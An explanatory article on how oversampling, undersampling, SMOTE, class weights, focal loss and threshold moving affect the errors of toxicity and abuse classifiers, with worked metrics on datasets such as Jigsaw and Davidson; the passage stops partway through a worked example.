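# Oversampling and undersampling in toxicity and abuse classifiers, and the errors they produce

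## Rare abuse categories and how a classifier's errors are counted

A toxicity or abuse classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text, usually a comment or a social media post, is abusive. Platforms use them to hide posts or to queue them for human moderators. Developers build classifiers by supervised learning, in which people label thousands of example posts and an algorithm adjusts a statistical model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Most of what people write is harmless, so most of the examples are labelled harmless. Insults are fairly common, but threats and hate speech are scarce. A label with few examples is a rare category (a "minority class" in machine learning), and the label with the most examples is the majority class.

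Oversampling and undersampling make the mix of abusive and harmless examples more even before training starts. Oversampling adds copies or synthetic variants of the abusive examples, and undersampling removes some of the harmless ones. The resulting model makes different mistakes from one trained on the original data, and whether that is an improvement depends on how one counts the errors.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

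A classifier assigns a text a score for each category. The Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, released in 2017 for a public competition are a standard example. Human raters could give a comment any combination of six labels (toxic, severe toxic, obscene, insult, threat, identity hate), so a model trained on this data gives every comment six scores between 0 and 1. A decision threshold determines which scores lead to a flag. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags a comment that scores 0.62 for threat but not one that scores 0.41.

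The threshold is a separate choice from the model. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, warn that this choice can drastically change results, and that a platform may apply many thresholds to the same scores or use the scores only to sort posts for review. Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, searched for the best threshold for each of the six Jigsaw labels. Other researchers leave it at 0.5. Where the categories exclude one another, a classifier may use no threshold and give each post the label with the highest score.

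### The confusion matrix and the measures built on it

Suppose a classifier looks for threats in 10,000 posts, of which 100 are threats and the rest are harmless. The table below, which uses invented counts, is a confusion matrix: it has the true label on one side and the classifier's decision on the other.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
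| Harmless | 90 (false positives) | 9,810 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

False negatives are missed abuse and false positives are false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are threats, here 60 of 150, or 0.40. Recall is the share of threats that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 90 of 9,900, or about 0.9%. Although this rate is low, the 90 false alarms make up 60% of the moderators' queue.

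F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For threats, it is 0.48. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. The harmless class has an F1 of 0.99. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, (0.48 + 0.99) ÷ 2, or about 0.74. It gives threats the same weight as harmless posts, even though threats are only a hundredth of the data.

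Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 98.7% in this example. A program that never flagged anything would reach 99.0%.

*A little goes a long way* (Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues, 2020) uses the training portion of the Jigsaw comments, which contains 478 threats and 159,093 other comments. A model that never flags a threat has 99.7% accuracy on this data and zero recall on threats. Its macro F1 is about 0.50, the average of nearly 1.00 on the majority class and 0.00 on threats, but readers need to know how macro F1 is scaled to recognize that score as a failure.

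Precision, recall and F1 can hide the same problem if researchers pool all classes before calculating them, which is called micro-averaging. In the invented example, micro-averaged F1 is 0.987, the same as accuracy. Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, found that most earlier work on hate speech had reported its results this way. In two studies that also gave results per class, the best F1 for sexist tweets was below the pooled figure, by 47 percentage points in one and 11 in the other. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, reported both overall and per-class results for a classifier that sorts tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. Its overall precision was 0.91 and its overall recall 0.90. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, so more than half of the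 tweets it labelled as hate speech were in other classes.

All of these figures depend on a threshold or a forced choice of label. Two other measures, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, describe how well the scores rank abusive posts above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold. ROC-AUC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. Borkan and colleagues describe it more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ordering. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. Random scores give a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of abusive posts, which would be 0.01 in the invented example.

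PR-AUC is very sensitive to false alarms when abuse is rare, so many practitioners prefer it. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) refutes the claim that PR-AUC is generally the better measure for imbalanced data, and shows that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positive labels are more frequent. Abuse data has such subgroups. In Civil Comments, a set of about 1.8 million comments from online forums, Borkan and colleagues report that 28.4% of comments referring to homosexual people are labelled toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments.

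A classifier can rank abusive text well and still flag very little of it. Juuti and colleagues trained a simple character-based model on just 25 threats, and it ranked most threats near the top, with a ROC-AUC of 0.973. But hardly any of them scored above the threshold of 0.5, so its recall was 0.03.

### How rare the rare categories are

Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, compared remedies for imbalance on eight datasets, and they describe each one by its imbalance ratio, written ρ. It is the number of texts in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest:

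ρ = N(largest class) ÷ N(smallest class)

Their table includes the tweets from Davidson and colleagues, a random sample of Civil Comments, and a collection described in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018). The labels in that last collection are normal, spam, abusive and hateful.

| Dataset, as used by Zhang and colleagues | Texts | Largest class | Smallest class | ρ |
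|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta 2018 | 46,452 | Normal, 72% | Hateful, 4% | 20.3 |
| Davidson 2017 | 24,783 | Offensive, 77% | Hate speech, 6% | 13.4 |
| Civil Comments (sample) | 5,000 | Non-toxic, 92% | Toxic, 8% | 11.5 |

The majority class in the Davidson row is itself offensive language. By van Aken and colleagues' count, 19,190 of the 24,783 tweets are offensive, 1,430 are hateful and only 4,163 are clean. Undersampling the majority class therefore deletes offensive tweets, and a false alarm for hate speech will often be a tweet full of slurs or curses. The ratio of 13.4 offensive tweets to each hateful one describes a different problem from the ratio of 11.5 in Civil Comments, where the majority class is harmless.

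The ratio also depends on the threshold the dataset's makers set for labelling a comment toxic. Up to ten annotators read each comment in Civil Comments, and *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) follows the usual rule of counting a comment as toxic if at least half of them chose "toxic" or "very toxic". A stricter threshold would shrink the toxic class and raise ρ for the same comments.

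Single categories of abuse can be far rarer than these figures suggest. The full Jigsaw set, training and test portions together, has 223,549 comments, of which 201,081 carry none of the six labels. Van Aken and colleagues list 21,384 toxic comments, 12,140 obscene ones, 11,304 insults, 2,117 cases of identity hate, 1,962 severe toxic comments and 689 threats. The toxic label covers 9.6% of the data and the threat label 0.3%. The training portion has roughly 333 other comments for every threat, and some of those are insults or obscenities, so "not a threat" does not mean harmless. Rare labels have remained hard to detect through several generations of models, and *CoGate-LSTM* (Mohammad, 2025) still describes threats and severe toxicity as labels that conventional models consistently under-detect.

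### Three ratios that are easy to confuse

Prevalence is the true share of posts on a platform that belong to a category. Measuring it is slow and requires a random sample. *HateDay* (2024) took every tweet posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022, removed the retweets, and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) puts the average prevalence of hateful tweets across languages at 0.29%, under Twitter's own hate policy. At that rate, someone who views 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one about every other day, though the study finds considerably higher exposure in some language communities.

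The ratio in a labelled dataset is usually much less extreme, because researchers search for abuse, often by keyword. Founta and colleagues estimated that abusive tweets make up between 0.1% and 3% of Twitter, depending on the label. About 4% of the tweets in their random sample were abusive or hateful. They then added about 10,000 tweets chosen for a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. In the finished dataset of 80,000 tweets, those two labels made up 18.5% of the annotators' judgements.

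The training ratio, which developers set, is the number of majority examples per rare example in the training data after any resampling. In *A Fusion of context-aware based BanglaBERT and Two-Layer Stacked LSTM Framework* (2026), a study of cyberbullying in Bangla, the largest category of abuse had 5,497 training examples before resampling and the smallest had 752, a ratio of about 7.3 to 1. The researchers tried both cutting every class to the size of the smallest and raising every class to the size of the largest. They resampled only the training data and left the validation and test data in their original proportions.

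Precision depends on how common abuse is among the posts being classified. Suppose the invented classifier from above, with its recall of 0.60 and false positive rate of 0.9%, is run on 10,000 posts that contain 10 threats instead of 100. It now catches 6 threats and raises about 90 false alarms, so its precision falls from 0.40 to 0.06 even though the classifier hasn't changed. A precision figure from a dataset rich in abuse is therefore of little use to a platform until someone adjusts it for the prevalence of abuse there.

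### Why few examples lead to low recall

Ordinary training minimises the total error over all examples, and 478 threats contribute only 0.3% of the terms in that total. Even a model that estimates probabilities correctly can miss threats because they are so rare. If a phrase is 100 times as common in threats as in other comments, it is strong evidence of a threat. But there are 333 other comments for every threat, so the odds that a comment containing the phrase is a threat are only 100 to 333, a probability of 0.23. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will not flag the comment. To be flagged, a comment needs wording that is more than 333 times as common in threats, and only the most blatant threats contain it.

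The problem so far has been relative rarity, meaning that abuse is a small share of the data. A lower threshold or a different training ratio can help with this. Absolute scarcity, meaning too few examples, is a separate problem. If the data contains only a few dozen threats, most of the ways people threaten each other never appear in it, and the model has no basis for recognising them. A dataset can have either problem without the other. If one per cent of ten million comments are abusive, there are still 100,000 abusive examples, while a balanced set of 50 comments has only 25.

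An experiment by Juuti and colleagues comes close to separating the effect of the class ratio from the effect of the number of threats. They trained four kinds of classifier on all 478 threats and 159,093 other comments, and then on a sample about one-twentieth the size, with 25 threats and 7,955 other comments. The ratio of other comments to threats changed only from 333 to 318, but recall fell sharply. On the full data, recall ranged from 0.33 for a convolutional neural network to 0.54 for BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text. On the small sample, the convolutional network's recall was 0.09, and BERT labelled every comment as a non-threat in all 30 repetitions. The comparison is imperfect because the number of other comments shrank by about the same factor, but nearly 8,000 remained, so a shortage of them is unlikely to explain the drop.

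Zhang and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect on Civil Comments. When they kept the ratio of non-toxic to toxic comments at 11.5 and increased the data from 5,000 comments to 20,000, macro F1 rose from 76.0 to 79.2. Doubling the data again, to 40,000, added almost nothing, presumably because with some 3,200 toxic comments, scarcity was no longer the main obstacle. A different sample of 5,000 with a milder ratio of 7.5 reached 79.0. This is only weak evidence that balance alone helps, because the milder ratio also raised the number of toxic comments from about 400 to nearly 590, and the scores in that condition varied by more than two points between training runs.

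Copying the 25 threats twenty times over would bring the training ratio down to about 16 to 1, but it would not add any new wording. New wording has to come from new data, which takes a lot of labeling when the category is rare. Zhang and Luo observe that labeling more hateful posts also means labeling far more harmless ones. At the rate in the Jigsaw training data, finding another 1,000 threats by random sampling would mean reading about 334,000 comments.

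## How oversampling and undersampling change the training data

A training set of 10,000 comments might contain 9,900 non-threats and 100 threats, a ratio of 99 to 1. Resampling changes the training set itself. Other remedies for the imbalance leave the set unchanged and change how the classifier learns from it or how its scores lead to flags. With either approach, the test data should keep their original proportions.

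### Copying and deleting comments

Random oversampling adds copies of threats until the set reaches a target ratio, which Zhang and colleagues write as ρ′. The number of threats required is the size of the majority class divided by ρ′. For a target of 10, that is 9,900 ÷ 10 = 990 threats. The program keeps the 100 originals and adds 890 copies drawn from them at random with replacement. Each threat appears about ten times on average, and most appear between 4 and 16 times. For a target of 1, the set must contain 9,900 threats, so each appears about 99 times on average and the set grows to 19,800 comments.

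Random undersampling deletes other comments until their number equals the size of the rare category times ρ′. A target of 10 keeps 1,000 of the 9,900, while a target of 1 keeps only 100 and discards 98% of the data. Some of the deleted comments are important for training the classifier. Suppose 50 of the 9,900 are hard negatives, meaning harmless comments that resemble threats, such as quoted song lyrics. If only 100 comments are kept, the chance of keeping at least one hard negative is about 40%. Zhang and colleagues mention EasyEnsemble as a remedy. It trains several models on different subsets and combines their outputs, so a comment missing from one subset can still appear in another.

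Combining oversampling and undersampling requires less of each. To reach a ratio of 5 other comments per threat, a developer might duplicate threats to raise their number from 100 to 500 and cut the other comments from 9,900 to 2,500. Each threat then appears 5 times, instead of about 20 with oversampling alone, and the set loses 7,400 other comments, instead of 9,400 with undersampling alone.

Zhang and colleagues combine oversampling and undersampling differently. They choose the size of the new set as a percentage of the old one, then draw equal numbers from each class with replacement. At 50%, the new set has 2,500 threats and 2,500 other comments, and about 2,200 of those other comments are distinct. At very small sizes, the new set can leave out some threats, because 100 draws with replacement from 100 threats pick only about 63 different ones.

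| Training set | Threats (distinct) | Other comments (distinct) | Training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 100 (100) | 9,900 (9,900) | 99 |
| Oversampling, target 10 | 990 (100) | 9,900 (9,900) | 10 |
| Oversampling, target 1 | 9,900 (100) | 9,900 (9,900) | 1 |
| Undersampling, target 10 | 100 (100) | 1,000 (1,000) | 10 |
| Undersampling, target 1 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 1 |
| Both, target 5 | 500 (100) | 2,500 (2,500) | 5 |
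| Both, 50% of original size, drawn with replacement | 2,500 (100) | 2,500 (about 2,200) | 1 |

No formula gives the best target, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune on validation data. The number of distinct threats never rises above 100, whatever the target.

### SMOTE and the trouble with averaging texts

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, is designed to create new rare examples instead of copies. In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) argued that copying leads a classifier to draw its boundary tightly around the few rare examples. They trained decision trees on mammography data with 260 rare cases and 10,923 others. Heavy copying produced much larger trees than SMOTE did, because the trees made a small region for each cluster of repeated points.

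SMOTE works on feature vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the examples. It takes a threat x_i, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other threats, and picks one of them, x_j, at random. Then it draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and places a new point on the line between the two:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

To reach a ratio of 1 in the running example, SMOTE makes 98 such points for each threat. The training set then holds 100 real threats, 9,800 synthetic ones and 9,900 other comments.

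SMOTE works best when a point between two real examples could itself be real. A tumour can measure 12 mm as easily as 10 mm or 14 mm, but interpolating between word counts can produce impossible values. Take the threats "I will find you" and "you will regret this". With λ = 0.4, the new vector contains "you" and "will" once each, "I" and "find" 0.6 times, and "regret" and "this" 0.4 times. No real comment could have these counts, yet the classifier trains on them. The new vector also contains more distinct words than either original. Chawla and colleagues recognised part of this problem and wrote that SMOTE on word counts would first need a feature selection step to reduce the number of words.

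Having many dimensions causes a separate problem. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, showed that synthetic points keep the average of the rare category but have only two thirds of its variance. If x_i and x_j are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the new point is (1 − λ)² + λ² times the original, which averages 2/3 over λ from 0 to 1. The synthetic threats would therefore vary less than the real ones, and would outnumber them 98 to 1. Blagus and Lusa worked with simulated data and gene measurements, where the variables far outnumber the samples. The same is true of a hundred threats described by thousands of word counts. But neighbouring threats share words, so they are not fully independent, and the loss of variance in text is probably somewhat smaller.

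In simulations with 1,000 variables, SMOTE barely changed the decisions of most classifiers. The exception was a method that labels each new example by its nearest neighbours. It assigned most new examples to the rare category because the synthetic points lay closer to them than real points did.

The survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, November 2026) reports these results and warns against extending the published claims for SMOTE to high-dimensional data. Half of the dataset entries in its audit that give a size have nine or fewer features. More recent theory supports the warning. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) compared SMOTE with plain random copying and found that SMOTE did worse in virtually all simulations, by a margin that grew with the number of dimensions.

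Interpolating between embeddings is more promising. An embedding is a vector that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Synthetic Feature Augmentation Improves Generalization Performance of Language Models* (2025) applies the SMOTE formula to embeddings and trains a classifier on the resulting vectors. These vectors can only train the layers that come after the embedding, so fine-tuning the language model itself still requires text.

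In *SMOTExT*, Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues (2025), including Chawla, interpolate between two embeddings of 4,096 numbers each and use a language model to decode the new point into a sentence. They tested this on newsgroup posts sorted by topic, not on abuse, and adding 2,600 decoded texts to 1,000 real ones raised macro F1 only from 0.838 to 0.840. They also concede that nothing guarantees that a point between two members of a class belongs to that class. In abuse data, for example, a sentence decoded from a point between two threats might be angry but not threatening.

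Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, applied SMOTE to hate speech and then trained language models on the result, so they too had to convert the synthetic points back into text. They represented each text by 1,000 features, which were words and two-word phrases weighted so that common ones counted for less. After interpolating, they used "cosine similarity-based synthetic sample mapping", where cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They gave little further detail, but this seems to mean that each synthetic point receives the text of the most similar real example.

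If each synthetic SMOTE point is mapped to the most similar real text, the method is close to copying. For vectors of equal length, a point less than halfway along the line from x_i to x_j is more similar to x_i, and a point more than halfway along is more similar to x_j. The mapping therefore returns one of the two parents, or occasionally a third real text that resembles both, so no new wording enters the training set. The main difference from random oversampling is that texts with many close neighbours get more copies and unusual ones get fewer, which is unlikely to help when the threats a classifier misses are the unusual ones. Nge and colleagues also combined SMOTE with class weights, so their results do not show the separate effect of either.

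ADASYN (adaptive synthetic sampling) uses the same interpolation but spreads the new points unevenly. A threat with four non-threats among its five nearest neighbours gets four times as many synthetic points as a threat with one. This concentrates the new data where threats and other comments overlap, but it doesn't solve any of the problems with averaging texts.

### Rewriting threats and generating new ones

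Text-level oversampling produces altered or new sentences rather than working with vectors. Juuti and colleagues compared several such techniques on their sample of 25 threats, keeping each threat and adding 19 variants of it, for a total of 500 examples.

Synonym replacement is the simplest of these methods. One version works out which sense of a word applies, then looks up synonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Another uses a database of paraphrases. Juuti and colleagues replaced about a quarter of the words that had a substitute. They suspect that the databases helped little with some classifiers because WordNet and the paraphrase database cover standard written English, while toxic language is colloquial. Replacements can also come from word embeddings trained on tweets, which cover slang better. But embeddings group words that occur in similar contexts, and such words can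 differ in meaning or even be opposites.

The same study tried adding a random sentence from a harmless comment to a copy of each threat. The label stays correct because the copy still contains the threat, even if the added sentence is about football. These copies teach the classifier to ignore the text around a threat, but they contain the same threatening words as the originals.

Masked-word replacement takes context into account. Zhang and colleagues hid a random share of the words in an abusive text and used HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained on abusive Reddit posts, to predict likely words for each gap. They picked one of the top candidates at random. In "I will hurt you", "hurt" could be replaced with "help", and the variant would still be labeled a threat. More often the hidden word is neutral, so the variant contains no new abuse.

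Their own method, abusive-lexicon replacement, addresses this second weakness. They merged five word lists into a lexicon of 3,331 abusive terms. The program swaps some of the lexicon words in each text for similar terms from the same lexicon. In a separate experiment, Nge and colleagues did the opposite, keeping hateful words and group names fixed while varying the rest of the sentence. Lexicon replacement suits insults and slurs better than threats, because a threat such as "I know where you live" contains no abusive term to replace.

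Zhang and colleagues also tried adding examples from another abuse dataset with similar labels. This adds real text, but it depends on both sets of annotators having meant the same thing by a label.

A language model can write new examples. Juuti and colleagues briefly trained GPT-2, an early text generator, on the 25 threats, had it write 19 texts for each one, and labeled them all as threats without checking them. Later methods usually add a check. *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (2025) describes the standard procedure for tabular data, which is to fine-tune a language model on the data, generate new rows under the rare label, and verify the label with a classifier or the language model itself. Verification removes obvious failures, but a checker trained on the same threats as the generator is likely to approve texts that resemble them and reject unfamiliar kinds of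 threat.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent effort, used eight language models to generate texts rather than starting from a small set of labelled examples. The models wrote about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers, and several automated judges labelled each text as hateful or not. The researchers then selected 67,000 of the 791,000 labelled texts for training, balanced across the target groups. This is different from balancing classes, because a dataset with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts can still contain almost no hate against some groups. Generating texts on this scale adds new wording, but its variety depends on the eight models and the judges, and it may differ from what people on a given platform write.

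### Comments with several labels

All these procedures assume that each comment belongs to one class. The Jigsaw labels overlap, and the rare ones seldom occur alone. *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) lists the overlaps in another dataset with similar labels. Of the 28 threats in that dataset, all are also labeled toxic, 25 are labeled insults, and 23 are labeled obscene.

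Suppose that in the running example 1,000 of the 10,000 comments are toxic, including all 100 threats. Copying the threats until there are 9,900 also copies their toxic labels, which unintentionally raises the toxic share of the data from 10% to 55% (10,800 of 19,800 comments). Threats also go from 10% of toxic comments to 92%. A single model that predicts all the labels together would therefore learn what "toxic" means mostly from 100 threats that each appear 99 times.

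*Dealing with Difficult Minority Labels in Imbalanced Mutilabel Data Sets* (Charte, Rivera and colleagues, 2018) analyses the general problem of resampling examples that carry several labels. Cloning an example with a rare label also clones its common labels, so the gap in frequency between labels may hardly shrink. Deleting examples with a common label can also delete rare labels. The paper discusses random methods that identify the rare labels, then either clone examples carrying them or protect those examples from deletion. These methods cannot separate labels that always occur together.

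The REMEDIAL algorithm splits an example that mixes rare and common labels into two copies, one with the rare labels and one with the common labels. Splitting a threat this way would produce one copy labelled as a threat but not toxic, and an identical copy labelled as toxic but not a threat. Both copies would be mislabelled under Jigsaw's scheme, so the method seems a poor fit for abuse categories where one contains another.

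Sushma, Vamsi Krishna and Nayak (2025), in *A Multi-Label Toxic Comment Classification Framework*, designed three undersampling schemes for the Jigsaw data. Their one-vs-rest scheme samples each label separately, reducing it to the size of the rarest label. The rarest label, threat, has 689 comments, so the six labels give 4,134 rows. A comment with several labels can be drawn once for each of them, so this undersampling scheme also creates duplicates. Another scheme draws a fixed number of comments for each label and preserves the natural overlaps between labels.

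The remaining scheme deletes comments with more than three labels unless they include a threat, severe toxicity or identity hate. Taken literally, this rule deletes nothing, because there are only three other labels (toxic, obscene and insult), so any comment with more than three labels must have one of the protected ones. Elsewhere the paper gives just threats and identity hate as examples of protected labels. If those were the only two, the rule would delete only comments labelled toxic, severe toxic, obscene and insult, with no other label.

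A simpler solution is to train a separate classifier for each label on its own resampled data. The threat classifier can then learn from duplicated threats without affecting the toxicity classifier. However, this requires six models instead of one, and none of them can learn from the connections between labels.

### Weights, focal loss and thresholds

Developers can also leave the data alone and change the loss, the penalty that training minimises. The usual loss for one comment is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Class weights multiply this loss by a number that is larger for rarer classes, often one divided by the size of the class. In the running example, the penalty for an error on a threat is then 99 times the penalty for the same error on another comment.

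This amounts to oversampling without the copies. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on comment x. If each threat appears k times in the training set, its loss enters the total k times:

total loss = Σ ℓ(x) over other comments + k × Σ ℓ(x) over threats

Giving each threat a weight of k produces exactly the same total loss as including k copies of it. Under random oversampling, each threat appears k times on average, so the totals are equal in expectation. Dividing by the number of comments only rescales the result. Undersampling by keeping each non-threat comment with a probability of 1/99 multiplies the expected loss on that class by 1/99, which gives the same balance as a weight of 99 on the threats.

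A weight cannot add information either. *FOSSIL* (2025) uses a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample:

N_eff = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

With weights of 99 for the 100 threats and 1 for the rest, the effective size of the 10,000 comments is only about 396. The weighted average loss is about as noisy as a plain average over 396 comments, assuming the losses vary equally in both classes. Undersampling to a ratio of 1 leaves 200 comments, so by this measure weighting and copying make better use of the data than deletion.

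In practice, each training step computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model) from a small random group of comments, called a mini-batch, rather than from the total loss, and then makes a small change to the model. With 32 comments per batch and no resampling, about 72% of batches contain no threat. Under class weights, threats therefore contribute nothing to the gradient in most steps, and when one does appear, its contribution is 99 times the normal size. With oversampling to a ratio of 1, about 16 of the 32 comments in each batch are threats, and each makes a contribution of normal size.

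An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, showed that resampling and weighting produce the same average gradient but different variance. If the target share of a class is a and its actual share is f, its contribution to the variance contains the factor a under resampling and a²/f under weighting. For threats, with a = 0.5 and f = 0.01, the factors are 0.5 and 25. In a toy problem with two possible solutions, they showed that weighting can push the model away from the better one unless the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, is small. By their formulas, correcting a 99 to 1 imbalance to equal shares requires a learning rate of at most 0.04 under weighting, compared with 2 under resampling. The optimisers commonly used for language models rescale their steps automatically, so the gap may be smaller for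 those models.

Resampling also changes the amount of training. Zhang and colleagues trained every model for ten passes through its data. At 32 comments per batch, one pass takes 313 steps on the original set, 619 after oversampling to a ratio of 1, and 7 after undersampling to a ratio of 1. If an experiment fixes the number of passes, its models therefore differ in the amount of training as well as the ratio.

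Frequent repetition can also reduce accuracy. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, tested batches that draw equally from every class, which oversamples rare classes without storing copies. With a 100 to 1 imbalance and as few as five images in the rarest class, this lowered accuracy even on the rare classes, which Yuan attributes to overfitting. Starting with ordinary batches and gradually shifting to balanced ones raised accuracy on rare classes from 10.8% to 13.5%. The study used images, but a text classifier can also memorise a threat that appears 99 times in each pass through the training data.

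Undersampling has the opposite weakness in large models. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses retraining only the last layer of a network. Cutting the majority class to the size of the rare one gave much higher error on both classes than weighting did, because it left fewer examples for the same number of parameters. In the running example, the number of parameters per comment would rise 50-fold. The difference in error disappears when there is plenty of data relative to the number of parameters.

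Focal loss weights comments by difficulty instead of by class. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class and γ is a setting the developer chooses. With γ = 2, a harmless comment with p = 0.99 keeps only a ten-thousandth of its loss, while a threat with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. Thousands of easy harmless comments therefore no longer outweigh the threats. The formula doesn't account for how rare a class is, so difficult harmless comments also gain influence, including the hard negatives that undersampling tends to delete. Developers can add class weights to focal loss to account for rarity as well.

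Moving the threshold changes the model's decisions only after training. Zhang and colleagues divide the model's probability for each class by that class's share of the training data, then choose the class with the highest result. If threats make up 1% of the training data, a comment with a 0.2 probability of being a threat gets 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20 for threat and 0.8 ÷ 0.99 = 0.81 for non-threat, so the system flags it. With two classes, this is the same as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the system can't catch a threat ranked below thousands of harmless comments without flagging those comments too.

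## Why resampling trades missed abuse for false alarms

Balancing the data before training has nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold afterwards. Under ideal conditions the effects are identical, which follows from Bayes' rule.

### How the training ratio changes the odds

The odds of abuse are the probability that a post is abusive divided by the probability that it is harmless. A 5% chance means odds of 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. For a post with text x, Bayes' rule splits the odds into two factors:

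P(abusive | x) ÷ P(harmless | x) = [P(x | abusive) ÷ P(x | harmless)] × [P(abusive) ÷ P(harmless)]

The odds that a post is abusive, given its text, are the product of two factors. The first is how much more common the text is among abusive posts than among harmless ones. The second is the number of abusive posts per harmless post. Random copying and random deletion select posts regardless of their text, so they change only the second factor. Suppose the original data has r harmless posts per abusive one and the resampled data has a smaller number, r′. A model that learns the resampled data perfectly then gives every post r ÷ r′ times the correct odds of being abusive.

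At a prevalence of 1%, r is 99, and balancing the classes multiplies the odds of every post by 99. A post with a true 5% chance of being abusive has odds of 0.053, which balancing raises to 5.2, a score of 0.84. A post with a true 1% chance now scores exactly 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the same posts that a threshold of 0.01 would have flagged before balancing.

| True chance of abuse | Score at a training ratio of 10 | Score at a training ratio of 1 |
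|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The phrase discussed earlier is 100 times as common in threats as in other comments. Balancing the Jigsaw data would raise the score of a comment containing it from 0.23 to 0.99, even though the comment is no more likely to be a threat.

The multiplier is the same for every post, so the order of the scores doesn't change, and neither does ROC-AUC or PR-AUC on a given test set. More posts cross the threshold, both abusive and harmless ones.

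*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to resample training data so that a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 makes the decisions that correspond to some other threshold t. The method multiplies the number of harmless training examples by t ÷ (1 − t). For t = 0.01 this factor is 1/99, which balances a dataset with 1% abuse.

The right value of t depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If correct decisions do no harm, the best threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of the two errors. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore right when missing an abusive post is 99 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. A developer who balances data in which 1% of posts are abusive, and leaves the threshold at 0.5, has adopted that ratio, probably without thinking about it. For the Jigsaw threats, the ratio would be 333 to 1. Elkan recommends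 training on the data as they are and calculating the threshold from the harm each error does.

### Recovering the true probability

A developer who knows how the data were resampled can reverse the effect. Let s be the score and β the share of majority examples that undersampling kept. The true odds are β times the odds implied by s, and solving for the probability gives the correction that Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) derived in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*:

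p = βs ÷ (βs − s + 1)

With β = 1/99, a score of 0.84 becomes 0.05, 0.90 becomes 0.083, and 0.99 becomes 0.50. The formula also works for random oversampling if β is 1/k, where k is the average number of times each rare example appears.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) give the general version, for more than two classes, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. The method multiplies each class's score by the class's true share divided by its share of the training data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the Davidson tweets, 5.8% are hate speech, 77.4% are offensive and 16.8% are neither. If a model trained on equal shares of the three classes gives a tweet scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, in that order, the corrected probabilities are 0.12, 0.82 and 0.06, and the most likely label changes from hate speech to offensive language.

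The correction requires the true share of each class. When the shares are unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate them by correcting the scores, averaging them to get new shares, and repeating until the shares stop changing. In a test on artificial data with a true share of 10%, this method estimated 14.7% using a model trained on equal classes. Correcting the scores with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true share.

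### A worked example with 100,000 posts

Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are abusive. A model reduces each post to a single number x, which is normally distributed in both classes with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless posts and 2.5 for abusive ones. At any x, the abusive curve is e^(2.5x − 3.125) times as high as the harmless one. A model trained at a ratio of r′ scores a post above 0.5 when this number exceeds r′, so the cut-off is:

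x = (ln r′ + 3.125) ÷ 2.5

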